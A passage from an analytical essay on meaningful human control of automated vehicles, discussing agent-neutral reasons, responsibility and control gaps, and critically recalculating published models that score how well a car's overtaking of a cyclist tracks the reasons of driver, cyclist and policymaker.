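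The second premise describes how some researchers use the condition. Calvert and colleagues wrote that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also determine who controls a vehicle by identifying the people whose reasons it tracks. But the premise is less well supported as a claim about the founding paper, which mainly uses the tracing condition to identify who is responsible.

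The notation used earlier makes the third premise clearer. Let *r*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) be the driver's reasons in situation *x*, and *r*<sub>E</sub>(*x*) the engineer's. To find out whether the car tracks the driver in particular, one would change her reasons, leave the engineer's alone and see whether the car behaved differently. This is possible with motivating reasons, because she can change her mind without the engineer changing his. But if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, then

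$$r_D(x) = r_E(x) \quad \text{for every situation } x$$

and no variation set contains a situation in which only the driver's reasons change. Whatever the car does, its behaviour fits both people's reasons equally well.

Tracking concerns what the car does, and the driver and the engineer have the same reason to want it to stop for a cyclist. A utilitarian might object that their reasons differ, since the driver can brake and the engineer can only improve the software, but that is a difference in their reasons for their own actions.

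The problem remains even if only some reasons are agent-neutral. The cyclist's safety plausibly gives everyone a reason to want the car to keep its distance, while a passenger's promise to attend a meeting gives the passenger a special reason to want it to go faster. The car's speed might then show whose control it is under, but how cautiously it drives around cyclists would not. After a collision with a cyclist, people would most want to know who controlled how cautiously the car drove.

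### Three ways forward and later replies

Veluwenkamp describes three ways to respond:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral | The account conflicts with classical utilitarianism and many other consequentialist theories |
| Track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular | The account loses the support of theories of individual responsibility and needs another justification |
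| Track normative reasons, but let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible | Tracking no longer shows whose control the machine is under |

He finds the last response the most plausible. It allows a vehicle to track reasons that everyone shares, and the people to consider for responsibility are those who understand the vehicle and their own role. The drawback listed in the table is serious. If a car behaves well but no particular person's reasons affect its behaviour, it is less clear why that behaviour counts as *human* control. Tracking then comes close to requiring only that the car behave well in a wide enough range of situations.

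*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a more recent philosophical paper, accepts that tracking concerns normative reasons but tries to preserve the connection between tracking and responsibility. Kevin Baum and his co-authors discuss an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The head has a reason to make time for students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to a particular institution. Baum and his co-authors argue that these reasons are agent-relative because she has them through her roles, even if their ultimate justification is agent-neutral. A secretary that tracks them therefore tracks her reasons. They concede that the account applies only when someone occupies a suitable role.

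A strict utilitarian could reply that everyone has the same reason to want the students to receive supervision, and that the role only makes her the person best placed to provide it. The proposal therefore works best for people who already believe that roles create reasons of their own, so it is a moderate version of denying agent-neutrality. It is also harder to apply to a car than to a secretary with one employer. An engineer has a professional duty to make the car safe, the taxi company has a duty to its passengers, and a supervising driver has a duty to watch the road. All three duties may require the same behaviour near a cyclist, in which case the car's behaviour alone would not show whose role-based reason it was tracking.

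With Frank Hindriks, Veluwenkamp has also questioned whether responsibility gaps exist. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) add in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their account, if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and people can have a reason to do something only if they can do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can assign it. A defender of gaps could answer that blame might be fitting even when there is nobody to bear it, just as a person may owe a debt they cannot pay.

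Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the concept of a control gap in place of that of a responsibility gap. A machine has a control gap if the control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. The impatient owner's car would have such a gap even if it never touched a cyclist. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap, and are indirectly to blame if their neglect leads to harm. One way to close it is meaningful human control, which enables an operator to correct the machine in the light of moral reasons. Other ways include safety barriers and restrictions on where the machine may operate.

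This fits well with leaving responsibility to the tracing condition. A car would need to respond to moral reasons to keep its risks acceptable, and investigators would look for blame in what people did or failed to do. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), similarly separates epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowledge, from what he calls control misalignments.

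### From measured preferences to reasons

Anyone building a mathematical model of tracking has to identify the reasons, and the obvious sources are surveys, interviews and recorded driving. These provide evidence of what people want and what moves them. In the earlier notation, *A* is the set of behaviours that the reasons support. If those reasons are normative, a survey of preferences estimates a different set, the behaviours that people want.

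A vehicle's score can depend heavily on whether it is measured against its owners' preferences or against normative reasons. Suppose a test contains 100 encounters with a cyclist in which the car can pass only by leaving a gap of 50 centimetres. Owners say they would want the car to pass in 80 of them and wait in the other 20. If the car does exactly that, it scores 100% against their preferences. But if the danger to the cyclist makes waiting the only acceptable behaviour in all 100 encounters, the car scores 20% against the normative reasons.

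Inferring normative reasons from preferences requires further premises. For example, cyclists have been found to feel at risk when a car stays behind them. To conclude from this that the car should overtake, a modeller must add that the cyclists' fear counts against following, and that it outweighs the reasons for staying behind, including any legal ban on overtaking. Almost everyone would accept the first premise, but the second is controversial, and measuring fear more precisely would not settle it.

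Preferences are a better guide to reasons in some cases than in others. A passenger's discomfort during a lane change is itself a reason against driving that way, so asking passengers is a sensible way to find out what the car should do. But passing closely, as the owner wishes, imposes a risk on somebody else, and a survey of owners cannot show that the risk is acceptable. A modeller could ask whether the people surveyed knew the relevant facts, whether the choice was theirs to make, and whether those who would bear the consequences had a say. Good answers would strengthen the inference from preferences to reasons but would not guarantee it, because even informed people can agree on something unfair.

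Numerical weights need a justification of their own. Kozlovski imagines an officer who must consider justice, deterrence and reconciliation when deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers. A program could assign a number to each and calculate a best response, but he thinks this would invent a unit of measurement that may not exist. The same worry applies to a model that weighs a cyclist's fear against a driver's delay. If the modeller fits the weights to drivers' choices, they describe how drivers balance the two. Using those weights to decide how a car *should* treat cyclists requires an argument that they are fair.

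## A first mathematical model of tracking when overtaking a cyclist

In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) presented the earliest model to calculate a score for tracking, using weights they chose themselves. They simulated a highly automated car that must decide when to pass a cyclist, and calculated how far each encounter was under meaningful human control. Later work has replaced this model, and one of its equations doesn't work as printed. But Calvert and Mecacci had to settle questions that later modellers also face, such as how to combine several reasons into one number.

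A year earlier, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) had already used numbers in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, counting what a newly licensed driver must be able to do at each level of automation. For a car without automation, they listed 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of behaviour that draw on wider knowledge in unfamiliar situations. For a level 2 car, the figures were 114, 250 and 81. These counts are relevant to tracing because they concern what a driver has to understand, but they don't measure how a car responds to anyone's reasons.

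### From a breakdown of reasons to a simulated case

Calvert and Mecacci first divided tracking into the people whose reasons can influence a vehicle and the reasons themselves. The people range from the driver to society as a whole. The reasons follow the proximity scale that Mecacci had developed with Santoni de Sio, with regulations and the values behind them at the distal end. They divided tracing into knowledge and capacity on one side and moral awareness on the other. Knowledge comes from training and experience, such as driving lessons and reading the car's manual.

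The simulation covers a small part of this scheme and leaves out laws and social norms. A level 4 car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way urban street, where it has limited but sufficient room to pass. Unlike the Tesla, it faces no legal conflict, so it only has to decide when to pass and how much room to leave.

The model scores two reasons: safety, which Calvert and Mecacci describe as a general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe, and duration, the driver's intention to finish the journey quickly. They call safety a tactical reason and duration a strategic one. A general moral intention seems to belong further up the proximity scale than a wish for a quick trip, but the labels don't affect the result because the model simply adds the two scores.

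They subtracted the widths of the car and the cyclist from the width of the lane, which left 1.2 m, and then treated both as points. The distances in the model are therefore real gaps. The cyclist rides at 4 m/s, normally 0.5 m from the kerb, and weaves from side to side. At time *t*, the displacement from the normal position, in metres, is

$$y(t) = 0.6\,\sin\!\left(\frac{t}{-5}\right) + 0.2\,M(t)$$

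where *M*(*t*) is a random number between 0 and 1. At the extremes, this puts the cyclist 10 cm beyond the kerb or 10 cm over the centre line, so the weaving is rather wild.

### Control as a sum

The model defines meaningful human control as

$$\text{MHC} = \text{Tracking} + \text{Tracing}$$

and tracking as the sum of the two reason scores:

$$\text{Tracking} = R_{\text{safe}} + R_{\text{dur}}$$

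*R*<sub>safe</sub> measures how well the car satisfies the reason for safety, and *R*<sub>dur</sub> how well it satisfies the reason for a short journey. Each score is meant to run from 0 to 1, so tracking can reach 2.

The safety score depends on the gap between the car and the cyclist, *w*<sub>cyc</sub>, the gap between the car and the centre line, *w*<sub>line</sub>, and the car's speed, *v*:

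$$S = \frac{\log\!\left(a_1 w_{\text{cyc}}/v\right) + \log\!\left(a_2 w_{\text{line}}/v\right)}{b}, \qquad R_{\text{safe}} = \max\big(\min(S, 1),\, 0\big)$$

The constants *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b* adjust how sensitive the score is. Calvert and Mecacci chose logarithms because driving close to something is very dangerous, but the danger falls quickly with distance. The second formula replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.

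With the stated constants, this equation cannot produce the behaviour they report. They set *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> to 1, *b* to 5 and the car's desired speed to 12 m/s. When the cyclist is 0.5 m from the kerb, 0.7 m of free width remains, and a car in the middle of it has 0.35 m on each side. Dividing 0.35 by 12 gives about 0.03, whose logarithm is negative, so both terms are negative and the safety score is 0. For a positive score at this speed, the car would need gaps of more than 12 m on both sides. Even at the cyclist's own speed, the gaps would have to exceed 4 m. The overtaking rule below requires a positive safety score, so the car would never pass.

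Measuring the gaps in centimetres solves the problem. This is the same as setting *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> to 100. With natural logarithms, the score for gaps of 35 cm becomes

$$R_{\text{safe}} = \frac{2\ln(35/12)}{5} \approx 0.43$$

Adding 1 inside each logarithm would also prevent negative values, but in metres the score would be only about 0.01, still too low for the car to pass.

The repaired formula doesn't reproduce every result in the article. Calvert and Mecacci report that the optimisation left the car's speed at 12 m/s throughout. Under the repaired formula, slowing to 11 m/s raises the safety score by 0.035 and reduces the speed part of the duration score by only 0.017, so the optimisation should have slowed the car down. Their program may have used a formula that differs from both the printed and repaired versions.

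### Duration, knowledge and capacity

The duration score falls as the car takes longer to pass, and also if its speed differs from the desired speed *v*<sub>0</sub>:

$$R_{\text{dur}} = \frac{c_1}{\sqrt[c]{T}} + (1 - c_1)\,\frac{v_0 - |v - v_0|}{v_0}$$

*T* is the time taken so far, and *c*, set to 3, controls how quickly impatience grows. The constant *c*<sub>1</sub>, set to 0.8, divides the weight between time and speed.

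The printed formula has a *c* in front of the root sign, which could mean a *c*-th root or *c* times a square root. A *c*-th root is much more likely, because the article marks multiplication with a dot elsewhere and there is none here. A cube root also gives a score of exactly 1 at *T* = 1 and the desired speed, whereas three times a square root would give only 0.47. The formula makes most sense if *T* counts the simulation's time steps of 0.1 seconds. If *T* were in seconds, the score after the first step would be 1.9, but it is supposed to be at most 1.

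Tracing is the product of knowledge and capacity:

$$\text{Tracing} = Kn \cdot Cap$$

Knowledge grows with the number of encounters, *k*:

$$Kn = d_1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k^h}\right)(1 - d_1)$$

It starts at *d*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and approaches 1. The constant *h* determines how quickly the car learns, but the article gives no value for it. Capacity depends on how many of those encounters went badly:

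$$Cap = d_2 + \min\!\left(1 - q\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{k},\; 1\right)(1 - d_2)$$

Here *n*<sub>bad</sub> is the number of bad experiences, *d*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 is the base level of capacity, and *q* = 2 sets the size of the penalty. The upper limit of 1 has no effect, because the expression can never exceed 1. A lower limit would have been more useful, because capacity would fall below its supposed base level if more than half the encounters went badly.

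Calvert and Mecacci omit moral awareness by assuming that the driver or designers know their role. The rest of the score has little to do with the tracing condition, which requires a person to understand the machine. In the formula, the knowledge value rises whenever the car encounters another cyclist, even if no human learns anything. A level 4 car has no supervising driver, so a designer or operator would have to study the record of these encounters for anyone's understanding to improve. The score is closer to a measure of the car's experience and reliability.

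### The overtaking rule and the optimisation

The car starts to overtake when

$$D = 2 \cdot Kn \cdot Cap \cdot R_{\text{safe}} - R_{\text{dur}} > 0$$

*R*<sub>dur</sub> measures how well the car has satisfied the reason for a short journey so far. It has a minus sign because this reason should favour overtaking more when it is less satisfied. As the car waits, the score falls and overtaking becomes more likely.

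Calvert and Mecacci first write the rule without the 2, then add it to balance the terms, noting that it has no physical meaning. The 2 still has a large effect. Without it, a car using the repaired safety score would not pass within 60 seconds at 12 m/s in its first encounter, even with the cyclist at the kerb.

The rule also lets a car overtake with smaller gaps as it gains experience. After 6.4 seconds of waiting, the duration score is 0.4. A new car with a tracing score of 0.4 then needs a safety score above 0.5 to overtake, which corresponds to gaps of about 42 cm on each side. With a tracing score of 1, it needs a safety score above only 0.2, which corresponds to gaps of about 20 cm. The cyclist has the same reason to want more room in both cases, even though an experienced driver may well need less room than a beginner.

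At each time step, the program also adjusts the gap and the speed to make tracking as high as possible:

$$\text{Tracking}\big(w_{\text{cyc}} + 0.01\,n_{\text{bad}},\; v\big) \rightarrow \max$$

The correction is meant to increase the gap by 1 cm for every past bad experience. Without it, the best position is halfway between the cyclist and the centre line, because maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two gaps also maximises their product, which is largest when the gaps are equal. Tracing is not part of the optimisation because it changes only between encounters.

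### One encounter by hand

Suppose the car is in its first encounter and has had no bad experiences. To keep the calculation simple, let the cyclist ride steadily 0.5 m from the kerb. With centimetres, natural logarithms and time in steps of 0.1 seconds, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Knowledge is 0.4 and capacity is 1, so tracing is 0.4.
2. The car has 35 cm on each side, so the safety score is 0.43.
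3. The first term of the overtaking rule is 2 × 0.4 × 0.428, or about 0.343.
4. The car overtakes once the duration score drops below 0.343.

| Waiting time | Duration score | *D* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.600 | −0.257 | wait |
| 6.4 s | 0.400 | −0.057 | wait |
| 12.5 s | 0.360 | −0.017 | wait |
| 17.7 s | 0.342 | just above 0 | overtake |

If the cyclist weaved, the time at which the car could overtake would change. With the cyclist at the kerb, the gaps would be 60 cm, the safety score would be 0.64, and the car could overtake after 1.7 seconds.

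When the car decides to overtake at 17.7 seconds, tracking is 0.428 + 0.342 = 0.77. Adding tracing gives a meaningful human control score of 1.17.

In the 200th encounter, if *h* is 1 and nothing has gone wrong, tracing is 0.997. The car then overtakes the same steady cyclist after 0.2 seconds, when the duration score is 0.835 and the total is 2.26. The total has nearly doubled, although the cyclist gets the same 35 cm, entirely because the car has a longer record and the driver waits less.

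### The simulation and its results

Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters in MATLAB, each lasting up to 60 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. Once the car begins to overtake, it completes the manoeuvre without checking again whether it is safe. It has to gain 12 m on the cyclist, which takes 1.5 seconds at the desired speed. If *t* in the weaving formula counts time steps, a full swing from side to side and back takes about 3.1 seconds, so the cyclist can cross from one extreme to the other during the pass. The program records a bad experience if the cyclist moves into the car's path, which would cause a collision unless the car took evasive action.

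They report that bad experiences became rarer as the car gained experience, and that it began to overtake sooner. At one point in their discussion they say that travel time increased, but this must be a slip, because they count it as an improvement. The score for meaningful human control rose over the 200 encounters, which they attribute to improvements in safety, duration, and the combination of knowledge and capacity. They plot these trends without stating totals, so it is hard to tell how large the drop in bad experiences was.

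The rising score is weak evidence of better control, although fewer near-collisions would be a real improvement. The score rises partly because the formula increases knowledge with every encounter, whatever happens in it. With *h* = 1, knowledge goes from 0.4 to 0.997 even if the car drives no better.

A near-collision also lowers the score only slightly at the time. If the 200th encounter is the first to go badly, capacity falls from 1 to 0.995, whereas waiting 6.4 seconds rather than 0.8 reduces the duration score by 0.2, which is 40 times as much. A bad experience also lowers the scores of later encounters, but by less each time. The safety score doesn't fall when the cyclist swerves into the car's path, because the program has already calculated it by then, when the car decided to overtake.

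### Adding tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing as *necessary* conditions. They hold that a machine is not under meaningful human control if nobody has the required understanding of it, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" the machine may be. Adding the scores for the two conditions doesn't treat each as necessary, because a high score on one can make up for a zero on the other.

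Multiplying the scores or taking the lower of the two would avoid this. The table compares the three methods for invented vehicles. The product and the minimum use the tracking score divided by 2, so that both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Vehicle | Tracking | Tracing | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

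The sum ranks vehicle A above B, even though nobody understands A and B does fairly well on both conditions. The product and the minimum both give A zero. They differ on B and C because a product lets a strong score partly offset a weak one, whereas a minimum depends only on the weaker score. The minimum seems closer to the idea of two necessary conditions, but it does not rise when only the stronger score improves. None of the three methods shows how much tracking or tracing is enough, which would require a threshold for each.

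Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the choice of a sum with equal weights "is arbitrary" and say there is no evidence for or against it. No experiment could decide the matter, but the definition of the two conditions counts against a sum, as does their own treatment of tracing. They multiply knowledge by capacity because knowing how to drive is irrelevant for someone who cannot move or give instructions. By the same reasoning, tracking should not compensate for a complete absence of tracing. The weights are also unequal in effect, since tracking can contribute 2 points to the total and tracing only 1.

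Tracking has a similar problem. A car that passes at once with a safety score of 0 and a duration score of 1 gets the same tracking score as one that scores 0.5 on both. The overtaking rule would prevent the first car from passing, because it multiplies tracing by safety and so requires both to be above zero. The score for meaningful human control therefore lacks a constraint that applies to the car's decisions. The objection is to using the sum of tracking and tracing to judge a vehicle. The program never uses this sum to choose an action, so replacing it with a product would not change the car's decisions.

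### A demonstration and its limits

Calvert and Mecacci defend the model as a demonstration that meaningful human control can be expressed in equations and used in a vehicle's decisions. They describe the parameter values as arbitrary but logical, warn against reading much into the absolute numbers, and invite others to propose better formulas. They think no scale could show that meaningful human control is 100% present, and that scores are most useful for comparing a system with itself at an earlier time.

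This is a fair defence of the arbitrary constants. It works less well for the comparison over time, because in the hand calculation the total nearly doubles with no benefit to the cyclist. Anyone using the model to monitor a vehicle would have to look at the separate scores.

Later researchers at Delft treated the model as a starting point. Suryana and colleagues credit it with initial variables but note that these were not based on evidence about real driving. In his dissertation, Suryana counts it among work that "remains primarily conceptual", although it includes equations and a simulation. Calvert and Mecacci both contributed to the Delft project's later overview, in which Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the proximity scale to put tracking into practice and a separate evaluation table to do the same for tracing.

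The scores also measure how well the car satisfies two fixed reasons, not whether its behaviour would vary with them. The equations could be used to test this. Suppose the passenger is in no hurry, so the duration score stays at 1 however long the car waits. In the 200th encounter, the car would then need a gap of about 42 cm to overtake under the repaired model, and it would stay behind the steady cyclist it had passed after 0.2 seconds. Its behaviour would thus vary with the passenger's hurry. But if a new law required cars to leave cyclists a metre, the car would still pass at 35 cm, because nothing in the equations represents the law.

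## Scoring planned trajectories against the reasons of several people

In 2025, Suryana and colleagues published two linked frameworks that add a policymaker's reason, representing the law, to those of the driver and the cyclist. The first is a supervision program that runs alongside a vehicle's planner and triggers a new plan when anyone's reason score falls too low. The second scores candidate trajectories, which are possible paths with speeds, and the planner can then choose among them. Both frameworks use nearly the same functions for the three people's reasons, and these functions explain most of the results.

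### Three reasons as functions

The policymaker's score measures whether the car keeps to its own side of the road. Let *d* be the car's distance in metres from the centre line, positive on the correct side and negative in the oncoming lane. The score is

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d > 0 \\ e^{0.2\,d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A car one metre over the line scores *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.82, at that moment.

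The driver's score depends on a clock, *t*<sub>D</sub>, which counts the total seconds the car has spent within 12 m of the cyclist, and on the current distance between them, *s*:

$$R_{\text{driver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_D < 10 \text{ or } s > 12 \\ e^{-0.2\,(t_D - 10)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The driver's patience lasts 10 seconds. Ten seconds after that, the score is *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.14.

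The cyclist's score is the product of two parts. Safety depends on the distance to the car, and comfort on the total seconds, *t*<sub>C</sub>, that the car has spent within 8 m:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > 8 \\ e^{-0.2\,(8 - s)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{comfort}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_C < 5 \text{ or } s > 8 \\ e^{-0.2\,(t_C - 5)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

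The supervision paper prints the safety part with its sign reversed, which would give a car 3 m from the cyclist a score of 2.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The scoring paper has the correct sign but does not state its distance and time thresholds, so the calculations below use those from the supervision experiment.

Suryana and colleagues took the thresholds from studies of cyclists and drivers, but the exponential shape has weaker support. They cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and infer that perceived risk changes quickly once a threshold is crossed. That finding is about probabilities, not metres or seconds. In his dissertation, Suryana says he chose the functions for conceptual clarity and that experiments should calibrate them.

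The constant 0.2 also determines how much the law counts relative to the driver's time before anyone has chosen a weight. It applies per metre in some functions and per second in others, so going one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as waiting one second beyond the limit lowers the driver's. The policymaker's score also has a narrower range. On the 7 m wide road in the scoring simulation, a car at the far edge of the oncoming lane is 3.5 m over the line and still scores 0.50, whereas the driver's score can fall almost to zero.

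### Supervising a vehicle as it drives

The researchers added the supervision program to the planner and controller described earlier. At every time step, it calculates the three scores and triggers replanning if the lowest is below 0.7:

$$\min\big(R_{\text{policy}},\, R_{\text{driver}},\, R_{\text{cyclist}}\big) < 0.7$$

When replanning starts, the program can temporarily lower the planner's large weight on traffic rules, so the planner also considers paths across the line. Engineers can therefore add the supervision program to an existing vehicle without building a new planner or controller.

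Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without supervision, the car repeatedly slowed down and sped up, and reached its goal at 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the driver's fell almost to zero, and the cyclist's fluctuated but declined overall. With supervision, the car followed the cyclist until the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook through the oncoming lane and reached its goal at 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dropped during the pass, and all three returned to 1 afterwards.

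By the formula, the driver's score drops below 0.7 after 11.8 seconds close behind the cyclist, so the reported trigger is slightly early. A threshold of 0.9 would trigger replanning after 10.5 seconds and one of 0.5 after 13.5 seconds, so the time of overtaking depends mostly on the assumed 10 seconds of patience rather than on the exact threshold.

The simulation shows that the trigger works, but not that overtaking was the right response. The driver's impatience triggered the overtake, but one of the principles Suryana and colleagues drew from their expert interviews is that a vehicle may not break the law merely for its occupants' convenience. The response they describe, lowering the penalty on illegal paths, is also the same no matter whose score has fallen. If the cyclist's score were low, the vehicle could restore it legally by dropping back. They acknowledge that the trigger only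 signals a conflict and that choosing between alternatives needs a further method.

The 0.7 threshold also has odd effects. The mathematical statement of the problem requires every score to stay at or above its threshold the whole time. No ordinary overtake could meet this requirement, because a car passing 1.5 m from the cyclist has a cyclist's score of at most 0.27. Taken literally, the rule would trigger another new plan in the middle of the pass. Yet on a road with 3.5 m lanes, a car driving along the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 m over the line and scores 0.705 for compliance, just enough to avoid triggering a new plan.

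A more serious flaw is that the driver's function measures time spent close behind a cyclist instead of delay. If the car drops back to 13 m and follows the cyclist from there, all three scores are 1 for as long as it stays there, although the driver arrives just as late. Calvert and Mecacci's duration score was better here because it included the difference between the car's speed and the driver's desired speed.

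### From moments to a trajectory

The scoring framework judges a whole planned trajectory, *T*, in five steps:

1. Calculate each reason's score at every moment of the trajectory.
2. Average these scores over the trajectory to get *F*<sub>ib</sub>, the score for reason *b* of person *i*.
3. Combine each person's reasons using weights α<sub>ib</sub>, which add up to 1 for each person.
4. Combine the people using weights *w*<sub>i</sub>, which also add up to 1.
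5. Multiply the result by a balance function, *B*, which is lower when the people's weights are less equal.

Written as one formula, this is

$$S(T) = B(\mathbf{w}) \sum_i w_i \sum_b \alpha_{ib}\, F_{ib}(T)$$

In the example, each person has one reason, so every α is 1. With equal weights of one third, *B* is also 1, and the trajectory's score is the mean of the three people's scores.

Suryana and colleagues applied this to a scenario with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. After the supervision program triggered replanning, they compared four trajectories produced by adjusting the planner's search.

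| Trajectory | How the car behaves | How they describe its priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Small-gap overtake | passes with minimal clearance | favours the driver, with limited concern for the cyclist and policymaker |
| Medium-gap overtake | leaves more room | balances driver and cyclist, with moderate concern for the policymaker |
| Large-gap overtake | leaves wide clearance and goes further into the oncoming lane | favours cyclist and driver, with least concern for the policymaker |
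| Following | stays behind | favours the policymaker and neglects the driver and cyclist |

Under equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues conclude that, in this context, overtaking with minimal clearance satisfies the tracking requirement better than staying behind the cyclist. This is surprising for a method meant to protect the cyclist's interests, and it depends heavily on two features of the mathematics.

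### Why brief harms are cheap

The first feature is the averaging over time. If the car is one metre over the line for a fifth of the trajectory and in its own lane for the rest, the policymaker's average is

$$0.2 \times 0.82 + 0.8 \times 1 \approx 0.96$$

For the same reason, passing close to a cyclist lowers the average score only a little. At 30 km/h, the car gains almost 7 m on the cyclist every second, so it is within 8 m for only about 2.3 seconds. Even if the cyclist's score were zero throughout, the average over 20 seconds would be about 0.88. Waiting behind the cyclist lasts much longer, so it lowers the average much more.

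A hypothetical 20-second example shows how much the method of combining scores over time matters. One car overtakes a cyclist immediately, spending four seconds one metre over the line and two seconds one metre from the cyclist. For simplicity, the cyclist's score is 1 the rest of the time. The other car follows the cyclist at a distance of 10 m. The table compares averaging the scores with taking the lowest score at any moment.

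| Car and method | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes, average | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Follows, average | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Overtakes, lowest moment | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Follows, lowest moment | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Overtaking scores higher on the averages, and following scores slightly higher on the lowest moments. Neither method suits every reason. Delay builds up over time, so an average measures it sensibly, but the calm seconds before and after a dangerously close pass do little for a cyclist. With the lowest moment used for the cyclist and averages for the other two, the overtaking car scores 0.74 and the following car 0.91.

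In the dissertation, Suryana uses the average in the simulation but presents it as one of several possible operators, and mentions weighted sums and accumulated costs as alternatives. These would not necessarily fix the problem, because both can also let a long harmless period make up for a brief serious one.

### Why the smallest gap won

Averaging favours overtaking over following, but it does not explain why the smallest gap scored best. That is probably due to the shape of the exponential functions. Suppose a car can pass one metre from the cyclist without crossing the line, and each extra metre of room takes it one metre further over. Ignoring any earlier close following, the scores at the moment of passing are as follows.

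| Gap | Distance over the line | Policymaker | Cyclist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.04 |

The second metre of room lowers the policymaker's score by 0.18 and raises the cyclist's by only about 0.05. An exponential falls most steeply just past its threshold and then flattens out. The cyclist's safety score therefore drops by 0.18 when the car comes from 8 m to 7 m away, but by only 0.04, to 0.20, when it comes from 1 m away to touching the bicycle. For a real cyclist, the last metre matters far more than the one between 8 m and 7 m.

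This means that the function represents the cyclist's reason poorly at the distances where cars overtake. If the function had fallen slowly at 8 m and steeply below 2 m, a different trajectory might well have scored best. The result does not mean that the car would hit anyone, because the planner and controller avoid collisions separately.

### Sensitivity to weights and the missing compromise

Suryana and colleagues also varied the weights. With enough weight on the driver, the small-gap overtake scored highest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large-gap overtake, and more on the policymaker favoured following. At some weightings, a slight change switched the car from one manoeuvre to another. This sensitivity is the main conclusion of the published version of the paper, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025).

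Some sensitivity to the weights is unavoidable when a car has to choose between a few distinct manoeuvres. If two options are almost equally good, a small change in priorities should be able to change the choice. But the framework does not determine the right weights, so a regulator who learned that the car's behaviour fitted one set of weights would still need to know why those weights were appropriate.

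The medium-gap overtake is not among the winners, although it looks like the natural compromise, and the table of gaps above suggests why. The 1 m gap has the highest weighted sum if the cyclist's weight is less than about 2.7 times the policymaker's, and the 3 m gap does if it is more. Both people's scores follow curves that bend upwards as the car moves over, so any weighted sum of them is highest at one end of the range and never at 2 m.

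Robotics researchers know this as a general limit of weighted sums. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, point out that a weighted sum may miss some relevant trade-offs even in simple planning problems. They propose judging each path by its largest weighted cost instead. Every path that cannot be improved for one objective without worsening another is then the best choice for some set of weights.

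To apply it to the three gaps, we can define each person's cost as 1 minus their score and give the policymaker three times the cyclist's weight. The largest weighted cost is then 0.75 for the 1 m gap, 0.70 for the 2 m gap and 0.99 for the 3 m gap, so the 2 m compromise is best.

The method is fast enough when there are only four trajectories to compare, but it is computationally harder when a planner has to search a large network of possible paths. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners of this kind, with comparable solutions. They also prove that, with *n* objectives, the path with the lowest weighted sum can have a largest weighted cost up to *n* times the lowest achievable. For the three people here, the worst-served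 person's weighted cost could be up to three times what it needed to be.

### The balance function

Suryana and colleagues added the balance function because they think meaningful human control fails if a relevant person's reason has no influence at all. The function compares the actual weights with ideal weights *w*\*, which are normally equal:

$$B(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}^*) = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right) \cdot \min_i\left(\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}\right)$$

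The first factor falls as the weights move away from the ideal, and the second becomes zero if anyone's weight is zero. They report that *B* is 0.487 when the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each, but the printed formula gives a different value:

1. The weights differ from one third by −0.133, 0.267 and −0.133, and the square root of their mean squared difference is 0.189.
2. The denominator is the square root of 3 × (1/3)², or 0.577.
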